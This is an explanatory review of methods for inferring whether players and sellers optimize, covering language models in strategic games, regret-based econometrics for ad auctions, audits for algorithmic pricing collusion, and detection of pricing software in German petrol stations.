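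Wang and colleagues stress that a program can predict a player well without working the way the player does. They treat the programs as hypotheses and suggest looking inside the language models for matching computations. The human program describes an average over hundreds of people, so it may miss richer opponent models that only some of them had. The language model that wrote the candidate programs had also been trained on scientific literature in which learning from payoffs and modelling opponents are standard ideas. Finding these ideas in most of the good programs is therefore weaker evidence than if the search had started without them.

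The programs also do not show whether a player would respond to different incentives. When the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by ten, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash still predicted the model's moves fairly well, with a score of 0.462. But this change does not affect which move is best. Making ties worth the most would be a more revealing test. An optimizer that expected its opponent to play paper would then play paper, whereas a player with a fixed habit of beating the predicted move would still play scissors.

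### Predicting someone who is predicting you

None of the chosen programs allows for an opponent who is modelling the player in return. People can reason this way, and psychologists describe how far they take it in levels. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, define a level-0 player as one who tracks how often the opponent makes each move, without considering why. A level-1 player treats the opponent as a level-0 player who is tracking her. A level-2 player allows for an opponent who is doing the same to him. This is recursive theory of mind, or "I think that you think that I think". (The numbering varies. Gill and Rosokha's level-0 players chose at random, and in that numbering, the programs above are level 1.)

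For example, suppose the first six rounds went like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Rock | Rock | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Rock |
| Counterpart | Rock | Paper | Rock | Rock | Scissors | Rock |

Both have played rock most often. If the counterpart simply goes by the most common move, its next move depends on its level:

| Counterpart | What it expects from the observer | What it plays |
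|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Rock, the observer's most common move | Paper |
| Level 1 | Paper, because a level-0 observer would expect rock | Scissors |
| Level 2 | Scissors, because a level-1 observer would expect paper | Rock |

The observer can now use Bayes' rule to estimate the counterpart's level. Suppose a player of any level makes the move in the table 80% of the time and each of the other two moves 10% of the time. The observer also considers a random player, and starts by giving each of the four types a probability of 25%. If the counterpart plays scissors in round 7, the probability of level 1 rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.33) = 60%. If it plays scissors again in rounds 8 and 9, while rock remains the observer's most common move, the probability rises to 83% and then 93%. The random player is the next most likely type after each of these rounds, at 25%, 14% and 7%.

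A counterpart that simply prefers scissors is not on the list, but its play so far would look the same as a level-1 player's. The observer can tell them apart by continuing to play. Once scissors has become the counterpart's most common move, a level-1 player expects the observer to play rock, and switches to paper.

Real players forget, make mistakes and change their minds, so Devaine and colleagues used a more flexible version. Their level-0 player gives recent moves more weight, and players above level 1 work out the opponent's level as they go. Each model has adjustable parameters for how quickly it learns and how erratically it chooses. Bayesian model comparison calculates how probable a person's whole sequence of choices is under each model, averaged over the possible values of these parameters. This averaging penalizes models that could have fitted almost any sequence. The higher levels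 have no more parameters than the lower ones, so extra parameters do not give them an advantage.

The comparison also included players with no theory of mind. Some learned from rewards, some tracked sequences of the opponent's moves, some repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss, and some chose at random. Without these candidates, the method would assign a level of theory of mind even to a player that chose at random.

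Devaine and colleagues had 29 people play a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. Their opponents were computer programs. One chose at random but picked one of the places 65% of the time, while others used theory of mind at different levels. The instructions described a game against other players in half of the sessions and a choice between two slot machines in the other half, but the programs, options and feedback were the same.

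People beat the more sophisticated programs when they thought they were playing against someone, and lost to them when they thought they were gambling. Models with sophisticated theory of mind best explained people's choices only in the first case. The theory-of-mind level that an observer infers therefore depends partly on what the counterpart believes about its opponent, and a capable counterpart may look like a level-0 player simply because it takes the observer for a machine. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites further evidence that people adjust their level to the opponent's apparent strategy.

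Higher levels are also harder to recognize from simple patterns. In simulations of hide-and-seek, Devaine and colleagues predicted the programs' choices from a weighted sum of past moves. The predictions were correct for 86% of choices at the lowest level but only 72% at the highest.

### Language models as judges of an opponent's type

An observer might give the record of play to a language model and ask what kind of player produced it. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models can do this while playing.

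In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play repeated two-action games. The prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which it was facing. In the easiest version, the types differed only in how often they chose each action. In the second, each type had separate frequencies for "blue" and "red" rounds. In the third, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to calculate how each type would play at equilibrium.

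The larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time in the easiest version. Accuracy fell below 65% in the second version and was sometimes close to the 50% expected from guessing in the third. Sobotka and colleagues measured accuracy both by asking the model and by training a simple classifier to predict the type from the model's internal activity. The classifier was more accurate than the model's own answers in most of their games.

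The models also learned less from each round as the game went on. If one type of opponent chooses action A 70% of the time and the other 40%, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 1.75, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. Llama 3.1's internal estimates changed by about the right amount early in the game but by too little later. Across the models, the correlation between actual and correct changes in their estimates had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10.

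The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by choosing the best response to the classifier's estimate of the opponent's strategy. One reason was a bias towards whichever action was labelled "A". An observer who saw only the actions would therefore have underestimated how much the models had inferred. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, largely closed this gap between inference and play in games with two actions but not in games with three.

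Good play can also lead us to overestimate what a model has inferred. In the payoffs-only version, the larger models chose the best response more often than in the easiest version, although their estimates of the opponent's type were least accurate. They may have reacted directly to the opponent's past actions without identifying its type.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, examined this difference in hide-and-seek. The language model's opponents included programs like Devaine's at levels 0, 1 and 2. Because the researchers had the code, they knew what each program predicted the language model would do and how likely the program was to choose each hiding place.

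Against the level-2 program, random play would win half the rounds. Qwen2.5-72B won 37% as the seeker and 34% as the hider, so the program must have found patterns in its choices. The much smaller 3B version did better, with 45% and 39%. Training the 7B version on examples of good moves raised its win rate from 37% to 52% as the seeker and from 36% to 49% as the hider. Similar training also improved the model's play, but afterwards its estimates of what the opponent expected were less accurate than a constant answer of 50%.

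The seeker's best move depends only on which hiding place is more likely, so a seeker who thinks the hider will go left with probability 51% makes the same choice as one who thinks the probability is 95%.

Xie and colleagues then had the models forecast the opponent's moves in recorded games, with different amounts of help. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the correct probabilities, together with the opponent's type and settings. Its typical error was 11 percentage points when it was given the type and settings. Without them, the error was 23 points, about as bad as always answering 50% had been in an earlier set of games. Leaving them out of half the training examples reduced the error without them from 22 points to 18. Forecasts improved for opponents at levels 1 and 2 but got worse for level 0.

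GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap. Given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated 52 of 54 probabilities almost perfectly. In a separate test without the rules, it first estimated what the opponent expected and then forecast the opponent's move. Its answers pointed to the best action in 36 of 54 decisions, where guessing would get about 27. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the correct one, this rose to 52. That is a large improvement, but the correct estimate leaves little to work out, because a player who knows what the opponent expects can find the best reply in one or two simple steps.

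Several combinations of type and settings can fit a short record, so some of the missing information may be impossible to recover. This ambiguity does not fully explain GPT-5.4's errors, because a predictor trained specifically for this task made better forecasts from the same records.

These results are compatible with the success of GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models in rock-paper-scissors. These models generally won more often against bots with fixed rules, which a player can beat by counting, than against bots that modelled their opponents. Against the two hardest bots of the second kind, they did little better than random play. Someone who wants to use a language model to detect whether a counterpart is optimizing could therefore ask it to propose candidate strategies, as AlphaEvolve does, and have an ordinary program calculate how well each one fits the record of play.

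## Testing advertisers' bids and sellers' prices for regret

Economists at a search engine that auctions advertising space can see what an advertiser bids but not what a click is worth to it, so they cannot work out the best bid and check whether the advertiser made it. They can instead look for a value per click at which the advertiser's bids would do nearly as well as any alternative. Regret measures how much worse the bids do than the best alternative at that value.

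### Regret over five rounds

Suppose an advertiser competes for a single ad slot in five rounds. The highest bidder gets the slot and one click, and pays the highest rival bid.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rival bid | €2 | €5 | €3 | €6 | €1 |
| Advertiser's bid | €1 | €4 | €4 | €4 | €4 |
| Result | Loses | Loses | Wins, pays €3 | Loses | Wins, pays €1 |

The advertiser wins two clicks and pays €4 in total. If a click is worth €4 to her, her payoff is €8 − €4 = €4. The next table shows what she would have earned by making the same bid in every round, with her rivals' bids unchanged.

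| Bid | Clicks | Total paid | Payoff if a click is worth €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual bids | 2 | €4 | €4 |
| €1.50 throughout | 1 | €1 | €3 |
| €2.50 throughout | 2 | €3 | €5 |
| €4 throughout | 3 | €6 | €6 |
| €5.50 throughout | 4 | €11 | €5 |
| €6.50 throughout | 5 | €17 | €3 |

Bidding €4 throughout would have earned €6, so her regret is €2, or 40 cents a round. In general, if u_t(b) is the payoff from bid b in round t and b_t is the bid she made, her average regret over T rounds is

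max over b of (1/T) Σ_t [u_t(b) − u_t(b_t)].

Her regret comes entirely from round 1, when she bid too low. If she keeps bidding €4, her total regret stays at €2, so after 100 rounds it averages 2 cents a round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero like this whatever the other players do.

Low regret is a weaker assumption than Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, everyone plays a best response, so nobody expects to gain by switching to a fixed alternative. But a bidder may have low regret while everybody's bids are still changing, and without being able to predict the other bids. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews some simple algorithms that achieve low regret. One of them, exponential weights, picks bids at random, with higher probabilities for those that would have earned more so far. If the algorithm is told what every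 bid would have earned, its expected regret over n rounds is at most 2h√(ln k/n) a round, where k is the number of possible bids and payoffs lie between 0 and h. For ten possible bids, payoffs of up to €4 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 12 cents a round.

### Inferring what a click is worth

*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers what a click is worth to advertisers from their bids, assuming only that they have low regret. The paper studies Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which shows several ads and ranks them by bid multiplied by a score. An advertiser pays only for clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position. Microsoft knows all the bids and scores, so it can rerun past auctions with a different bid.

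For every alternative bid b′, the researchers calculate ΔP(b′), the average number of extra clicks per auction it would have brought, and ΔC(b′), the average extra payment. If v is the value of a click and ε is the advertiser's regret, then

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

The pairs of v and ε that satisfy all these inequalities form the rationalizable set. In the five-round example, three of the alternative bids determine it. Let R be the advertiser's total regret:

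- Bidding €4 throughout would have won one more click for another €2, so a click is worth at most €2 + R.
- Bidding €1.50 throughout would have won one click fewer and saved €3, so a click is worth at least €3 − R.
- Bidding €2.50 throughout would have won the same number of clicks for €1 less, so R is at least €1, whatever a click is worth.

If the advertiser's regret was €1, a click is worth between €2 and €3 to her. If it was €2, the range widens to between €1 and €4. An observer who assumed the lowest possible regret would underestimate the true value of €4. Nekipelov and colleagues pick the value at which the advertiser lost the smallest share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the example, that share is a third at any value from €3 to €5 and larger at any other value, so this method gives a range that includes the true value.

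The researchers applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing accounts in one industry. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was bidding. Each account had many listings, which are ads with their own bids. In a typical account, the bids on about 30% of listings were consistent with some value and almost no regret. For the other listings, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value.

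Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that the listings with higher regret were still learning. One such listing was raising its bid during the week, which fits this explanation. But an advertiser could also show regret because its value changed during the week or because it was bidding badly. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because nobody outside the advertisers' firms knew the true values.

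Low regret is not evidence of adaptation either. In the five-round auction, somebody who bids €4 every time has no regret if a click is worth €4, so an observer who is free to choose the value can always find one that justifies a constant bid. The same is true on Bing if extra clicks get steadily more expensive, as the researchers assume, so an advertiser who picked a bid at random and never changed it would pass the test.

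### A check against known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method in a laboratory, where they randomly assigned each player a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. The 120 players competed in groups of five for five ad positions, with one auction a second for 25 minutes. Half the groups played under a payment rule like Bing's and half under a rule that makes it best to bid one's true value. Under each rule, players in half the groups knew their values from the start, while the others had to work them out from their earnings.

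The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often over time, but their regret still fell. In the second half of the session, they earned 10% to 20% less than the best fixed bid would have, depending on the payment rule and whether they knew their value. The shortfall was less than 6% for players with the highest value and more than half for those with the lowest. Players with low values do best by accepting a poor position, but many kept bidding too much. Because values were assigned at random, the difference in regret came from the players' situation rather than the kind of people they were.

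To estimate a player's value, Nisan and Noti took the value between 1 and 60 that gave the lowest regret over the last 750 auctions. They compared the results with methods that assume equilibrium. The errors below are root mean squares, as a percentage of the true value:

| Payment rule | Lowest regret | Methods that assume equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Like Bing's | 25.5% | 28.9% and 30.6% |
| Bidding one's value is best | 23.4% | 23.4% |

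Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, though errors of about 25% are large.

The method failed for players with low values. Under the second rule, the error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Under the rule like Bing's, the estimates for players with the lowest value were 37% too high on average. A player who overbids looks like a sensible player with a higher value, so estimating a player's value from the bids hides part of the failure to optimize.

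In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti allow for such mistakes by averaging over all possible values, weighting each by e^(−λ × regret). The constant λ sets how strongly they expect people to avoid regret. In one session of a two-action game, a player's regret was lowest if a hidden payoff was 13, but it rose far more steeply above 13 than below, so a somewhat lower payoff was nearly as plausible as 13, unlike a higher one. The weighted average was 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10. In the ad auctions, this method cut the typical error from 8.0 to 5.1 coins under the rule like Bing's, and from 6.3 to 4.2 under the other rule.

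### An audit for pricing algorithms

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose using regret to check whether pricing algorithms collude. American courts usually require evidence that firms communicated, and algorithms that arrive at high prices on their own may leave none. Their audit uses only the record of what a seller charged and sold.

In their example, one buyer arrives in each round, and the buyer's values for the two sellers' goods are random numbers between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the good whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if both goods cost more than they are worth to the buyer. The table shows each seller's profit per buyer at the equilibrium prices and at a pair of collusive prices.

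| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Equilibrium price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Profit at equilibrium | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Collusive price | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Profit if both collude | 0.171 | 0.120 |
| Best price if only the other colludes | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Profit at that price | 0.177 | 0.130 |

Both sellers earn more by colluding than at equilibrium, but each could earn still more by undercutting the other. By not undercutting, seller 1 gives up about 0.006 per buyer and seller 2 about 0.009. These amounts are their regret, and the audit treats persistent regret as a sign of collusion.

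A test for ordinary regret can miss collusion by a seller that charges different buyers different prices. Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66, and seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with the best single price, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it lowered its 0.66 price to 0.60.

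Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret. For each price p that the seller charged, they find the price q that would have earned the most in those same rounds, then add up the gains:

Σ_p max over q of (1/T) Σ_(t: p_t = p) [u_t(q) − u_t(p)].

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of prices, possibly linked between sellers, in which no seller gains by replacing any of its prices with another.

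Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that a test for ordinary regret can fail even when no seller has private information. They construct a market in which one seller steers a common type of no-regret algorithm into charging high prices for a good part of the game. Both sellers earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet their ordinary regret shrinks to zero. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that sellers can charge arbitrarily high prices and still have no ordinary regret, although two standard no-regret algorithms settled on competitive prices in its simulations.

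### What the seller must record

The regulator does not know a seller's cost exactly, only a range that contains it. Hartline, Long and Zhang call a seller plausibly non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks to zero for at least one cost in that range. For every round, the seller must log the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which its algorithm could have chosen each possible price. The test then has four steps:

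1. The regulator estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices. A sale at a price that the algorithm had a 5% chance of choosing counts as 20 sales at that price, to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm chose another. This gives the right answer on average.
2. For an assumed cost, the regulator calculates the calibrated regret.
3. The regulator repeats this for every cost in the range and keeps the lowest regret.
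4. The regulator adds a margin of error, which is larger if the seller rarely tried some prices. The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target r.

An algorithm that does not try every price can start doing so by occasionally picking one at random. These random picks cost it some profit, but without them the record would not show how other prices would have done.

The number of rounds that guarantees an accurate result is

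T = 2 ln(2k²/α) (k p̄/r)² (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π is the lowest probability of any price in any round, and α is the accepted chance of error. To catch seller 1 in the example, the target has to be about 0.003. With ten prices of up to 1, a probability of at least 0.1% for each and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 185 trillion rounds. Better proofs alone would not help much, because the margin of error is part of the test. If the least likely price always had a probability of 0.1%, even a perfectly competitive seller could not pass in fewer than 46 trillion rounds. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the method needs a lot of data, and consider it more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

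Their refinement also lets sellers avoid some prices altogether. For example, a shop might charge 2.99 but never 3.00. For any price the seller did not try, the regulator assumes the worst, which is that the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried, or to every buyer if it tried no lower price. A seller that charges the same price in every round will usually fail, because the regulator has no evidence that a higher price would have lost it any customers. An advertiser that always makes the same bid can still pass the Bing test, because Microsoft can calculate what other bids would have achieved.

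### When the regulator doesn't know the cost

A high cost can make a collusive price look competitive. Hartline and colleagues showed this in 2025 by simulating the same two sellers with prices in steps of 0.05. Each seller used a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each price's value. This version had no memory of the rival's prices, but errors in its estimates kept prices high. After a million rounds, the sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

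Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the regulator would flag the seller if it knew the true cost, but not if it thought the cost could be 0.3. The estimate is lower at 0.3 because 0.60 is the best price against a rival charging 0.65 when a seller's cost is about 0.26. As with the overbidding players in the laboratory, this method would lead the regulator to mistake a failure to respond to payoffs for a response to different payoffs.

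The researchers recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. They also suggest that firms selling pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. This would not stop a customer from deliberately entering a false cost.

### What passing and failing show

A seller that passes has charged close to the most profitable prices for some plausible cost, given what its rivals charged. If demand kept changing during the audit, a fixed price would rarely pass, so passing is good evidence that the seller responds to payoffs. In a stable market the evidence is weaker, because a well-chosen fixed price with a few random departures could also pass.

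A seller can pass the audit without meaning well. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one, and passes if the competitive one comes up. They accept this result because they want the audit to test the outcome, not the algorithm, and they argue that observable data could not support a judgement of the algorithm anyway. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what a counterpart would do next time.

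A seller that fails the audit may still be optimizing. It may keep its price high because it expects its rival to punish a cut, and may earn more in the long run by doing so. Regret takes the rival's moves as given, so this seller still has regret, just as a player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat does. Hartline, Long and Zhang regard this as collusion, which makes sense for a regulator. But for an observer looking for optimizers, a failure may mean that the seller plans further ahead than its competitors or that its algorithm is bad. The researchers admit that the audit would also catch bad algorithms, but argue that a seller seeking profit has little reason to use one.

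### Dependence between sellers

The audit examines one seller at a time, so it provides little evidence of whether sellers' prices depend on each other. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that tests of a single bidder's record can miss dependence that comparing two bidders' records would reveal.

Such dependence can be innocent. Hotels in a business district may all raise their prices during the week because that is when business travellers come. Learning algorithms can also create dependence by themselves, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They illustrate the idea with a learner that has three actions in a market that changes halfway through:

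| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the first half | 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff in the second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 overall. But a learner with no calibrated regret must play action 1 in the first half and then action 2 in at least half of the remaining rounds, so it averages at least 1/4 per round. Its actions therefore carry information about the state of the market. The full proof replaces the market with a second algorithm that adjusts gradually, and the two algorithms' actions become linked in a way that benefits them.

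Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information between pricing algorithms would also rule out algorithms that learn to compete. They concede that their games are worst cases, so the result does not show how strong the link between exchanging information and learning to compete would be in a typical market. Still, because of this result, a regulator who finds two sellers' prices moving together needs further evidence before calling it collusion.

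### Missing bids in procurement auctions

In some auctions, a gap between the bids can be evidence about whether bidders are optimizing. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) studied Japanese procurement auctions, in which firms compete for public contracts and the lowest bid wins. They found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one.

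Suppose a firm bids €100,000 in each of 100 auctions and wins 40 of them, and no rival ever bids between €100,000 and €101,000. By bidding €101,000 each time, the firm would have won the same 40 contracts and earned another €1,000 on each. A single gap could be luck, but a competing firm would not keep passing up this money. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms know about each other. A cartel could produce the pattern by having its designated losers bid clearly too high.

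The firm's cost does not matter in the procurement screen, because a higher price for the same contracts is better at any cost, whereas in the audit of pricing algorithms a high enough cost can justify a high price. The screen also doesn't need firms to try random bids, since the auction's rules determine who would have won with a different bid. It allows a firm's costs to change from one auction to the next. But it requires every firm's bids, and it tests only deviations in which a firm raises or lowers all its bids by the same proportion.

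In *Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier version of the paper, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues call such screens "safe tests", which competitive bidders always pass but colluding bidders may pass too. A failure is therefore strong evidence against competition, but a pass is only weak evidence for it. In a field experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi showed some firms evidence of possible bid-rigging. Those firms' later bids passed a test for it, but the researchers concluded that the firms had probably kept colluding and were hiding the evidence.

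## Finding pricing software in German petrol prices

Measuring a seller's regret requires knowing or estimating what it would have earned at other prices. An observer who sees only prices can't do this, but may notice when a seller starts setting them differently. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used such changes to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software, and then asked how the software affected their profit margins.

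According to trade publications, software that sets petrol prices by machine learning became widely available in Germany in 2017. Neither the stations nor the software companies published who used it. But since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes to a public register almost immediately. The researchers therefore had a minute-by-minute record of prices at 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018.

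### Dating a change in behaviour

The software companies advertised that their products reacted quickly and continuously to the market. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four markers of such behaviour, which Clark and Ershov (2023) list in a summary of the study:

- how many times a day the station changes its price
- how quickly it responds when a competitor changes its price
- how strongly its price responds to shocks in the price of crude oil
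- how strongly its price responds to local weather shocks

A structural-break test finds the week in which a marker most clearly changed. A 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which used three markers, fits this equation to each station's weekly record:

y_t = α + β D_t(τ) + γ X_t + ε_t.

Here y_t is the marker in week t, X_t is the price of crude oil, and ε_t is the unexplained remainder. D_t(τ) is 0 before week τ and 1 from then on, so β is the size of the jump in week τ. The test calculates an F-statistic for each of about 110 values of τ, leaving out the first and last 15% of the period. The F-statistic is higher when the jump explains more of the variation in the marker, so the week with the highest F-statistic is the best candidate for the break.

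For example, suppose a station changes its price 6 times a day for a year and a half, then 9 times a day for another year and a half. Suppose also that the weekly figures vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore the oil price. Splitting the record at the week when the rate changed gives an F-statistic of about 350. Splitting it half a year too early puts some of the weeks with 6 changes a day in the second part, which lowers that part's average to 8.25 and the F-statistic to about 80.

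The highest of 110 F-statistics will often be large by chance, so a break is significant only if the highest one is at least 8.68. For a single week chosen in advance, about 3.9 would be enough. In this example, a lasting jump of 0.5 price changes a day would still be significant. A gradual trend can also produce a significant break, even though it has no single date.

In the 2021 draft, 12,919 of 13,022 stations had a break in the number of price changes, so a single break is weak evidence that a station adopted pricing software. Assad and colleagues flag a station as an adopter only if its best candidate weeks for at least two markers fall within four weeks of each other.

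The share of stations flagged depends on the version of the study. A 2020 draft allowed eight weeks between breaks, which produced the often-quoted figure of 30%. The introduction to the 2021 draft still gives about 30%, but the count in that draft is 21% of all stations. The figures below for the accepted version are from Clark and Ershov's summary.

| Version | Markers | Longest gap between breaks | Stations flagged | Rise in margins where every station adopted |
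|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 3 | 8 weeks | 4,441, or about 30% | 28% |
| 2021 draft | 3 | 4 weeks | 3,323, or 21% | 38% |
| Accepted version | 4 | 4 weeks | About 20% | Almost 40% |

The last column covers two-station markets in the drafts and two- or three-station markets in the accepted version. Later work sometimes uses an older figure. For example, the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) gives 28%.

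### What happened to margins

A station's margin, which is its price less tax and the regional wholesale price, averaged 8.3 cents a litre. In the 2021 draft, a direct comparison showed practically no change in margins after adoption, even after controlling for permanent differences between stations and events that affected all of them. But stations choose whether to adopt. A station might buy the software because a new competitor is reducing its margin, for example, and this would hide any gain from the software.

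The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects whether a station adopts the software but has no other effect on its margin. They chose adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand. Headquarters can offer training, technical support and subsidies, and it decides for the whole country rather than in response to one station's troubles. Its decisions were also secret, so the researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that they had flagged as a proxy. When this share was ten percentage points higher, a station was 6.5 percentage points more likely to be flagged itself.

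The 2021 draft gives these estimates, in cents per litre. A monopoly station is the only station in its postcode, and a duopoly is a postcode with two.

| | Change in mean margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly station adopts | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Station with competitors adopts | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| One station in a duopoly adopts | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations in a duopoly adopt | +3.2 | 1.2 |

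The changes are statistically significant only for stations with competitors and for duopolies where both stations adopted the software. The published version reaches the same conclusion and extends it to three-station markets, where margins rose only if all three adopted. If the software had simply predicted demand better, monopoly stations should have gained too. Assad and colleagues therefore conclude that the software weakened competition.

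The 2021 estimates are less certain than this suggests. The margin of error for monopoly stations includes a gain of 1.3 cents, more than the estimate for stations with competitors. The duopoly result depends on about 100 postcodes where the researchers flagged both stations, and the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.6 cents. Clark and Ershov report that in the accepted version the effect was much stronger for stations with competitors than for monopolies.

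The instrument can also rise when no station has adopted software. Suppose a brand's headquarters told its stations to change prices more often and aim for higher margins. Many of its stations would then show breaks, the instrument would rise, and the higher margins would be wrongly attributed to software. As a check, the researchers replaced the brand's share with that of another brand and found no effect. This makes a nationwide trend a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make a change of policy within the brand any less likely.

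A second instrument, the quality of local broadband, avoids this problem because headquarters doesn't control it. The estimate based on broadband also showed higher margins, which supports the main result. The size of the effect is less certain, since the broadband estimate was five times the main estimate in the 2020 draft and somewhat larger than the main estimate in the 2021 draft.

### How many flags could be false

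No list of true adopters exists, so nobody can calculate the test's false positive rate or its power. The best evidence for the method is that more than half of the flagged stations changed their behaviour in the spring or summer of 2017, about when the software was said to arrive. But anything else that changed petrol pricing at that time would produce the same pattern.

Some flags must be coincidences. If break dates were spread evenly over the 110 weeks, and the markers at a station broke independently, two breaks would fall within four weeks of each other about 8% of the time. The counts in the 2021 draft allow a rough comparison:

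| Pair of markers | Stations with breaks within four weeks | As a share of stations with both breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of price changes | 2,465 | 21% |
| Number of price changes and response time | 695 | 13% |
| Size of price changes and response time | 512 | About 11% |

On these assumptions, chance would flag about 1,600 stations, roughly half the number actually flagged. The true number of accidental flags could be higher or lower because the dates were not spread evenly. The accepted version has four markers and therefore six pairs, so coincidences are more likely unless significant breaks are rarer in the new markers.

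Shifts in the number and size of price changes coincide most often, but a single change in pricing policy can affect both. Around 2016, the two largest brands, Aral and Shell, began to raise prices around midday, interrupting the usual daily pattern, and smaller brands followed. A station that added a midday increase would change its price more often and by a different average amount, with or without new software. Removing all markets with a Shell station left the estimated effect on margins about the same, as did removing all Aral stations. The accepted version no longer uses the size of price changes as a marker.

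A station could also be flagged because it was reacting to a neighbour's software. This can't have happened everywhere, since the researchers flagged only one of the two stations in about 390 duopolies. The test can also miss stations that already had the software in January 2016, or whose software priced much as their managers had, because neither would show a break.

Assad and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, because adopters that the test missed end up in the comparison group and dilute the effect. This is right for a direct comparison, but random labelling errors inflate an estimate that uses an instrument, which here is support from headquarters. Suppose the test misses 30% of adopters and wrongly flags 10% of other stations. Support from headquarters would then seem to increase adoption by only 60% of the true amount. The instrumental estimate divides the change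 in margins by the change in adoption, so it would be about 1.7 times the true effect.

*Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* shows why it matters to test detection methods on cases where the answer is known. In it, Holt, Igami and Scheidegger compared ten methods for finding a common pattern in which petrol prices jump and then slowly fall. Most methods were accurate on data from two Australian states, but only a few could find the subtler cycles in Germany. Whether cycles appeared to go with higher or lower markups also depended on the method. Researchers who infer hidden behaviour from prices and then relate it to margins may therefore get results that depend on their detection method.

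*Smoothing splines with some discontinuities* (2026) uses weekly Italian fuel prices, for which the true break dates are public, to test a method for finding breaks. For example, Italy cut fuel duty by 25 cents a litre on 22 March 2022 and ended the last of the cut on 1 January 2023. Researchers can use such data to check whether a method dates a break correctly. To tell whether pricing software caused a break in Germany, they would also need to know who used the software. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities collect this information through a census of petrol-pricing software.

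### What the software was trying to do

Even a correct flag shows only that a station's behaviour changed, not that its new software was optimizing. A program that follows fixed rules could also change prices more often and respond to competitors sooner. The oil and weather markers come closer to testing how a station responds to incentives, because oil affects its costs and weather can affect demand. But a station that always adds the same markup to its wholesale cost will also follow the oil price.

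The 2021 draft found that after both stations in a duopoly adopted pricing software, one was 18 percentage points more likely to answer the other's price cut with its own within five minutes. It was no more likely to follow a price increase. Matching cuts this quickly could discourage them, but a one-line rule to match every cut would have the same effect.

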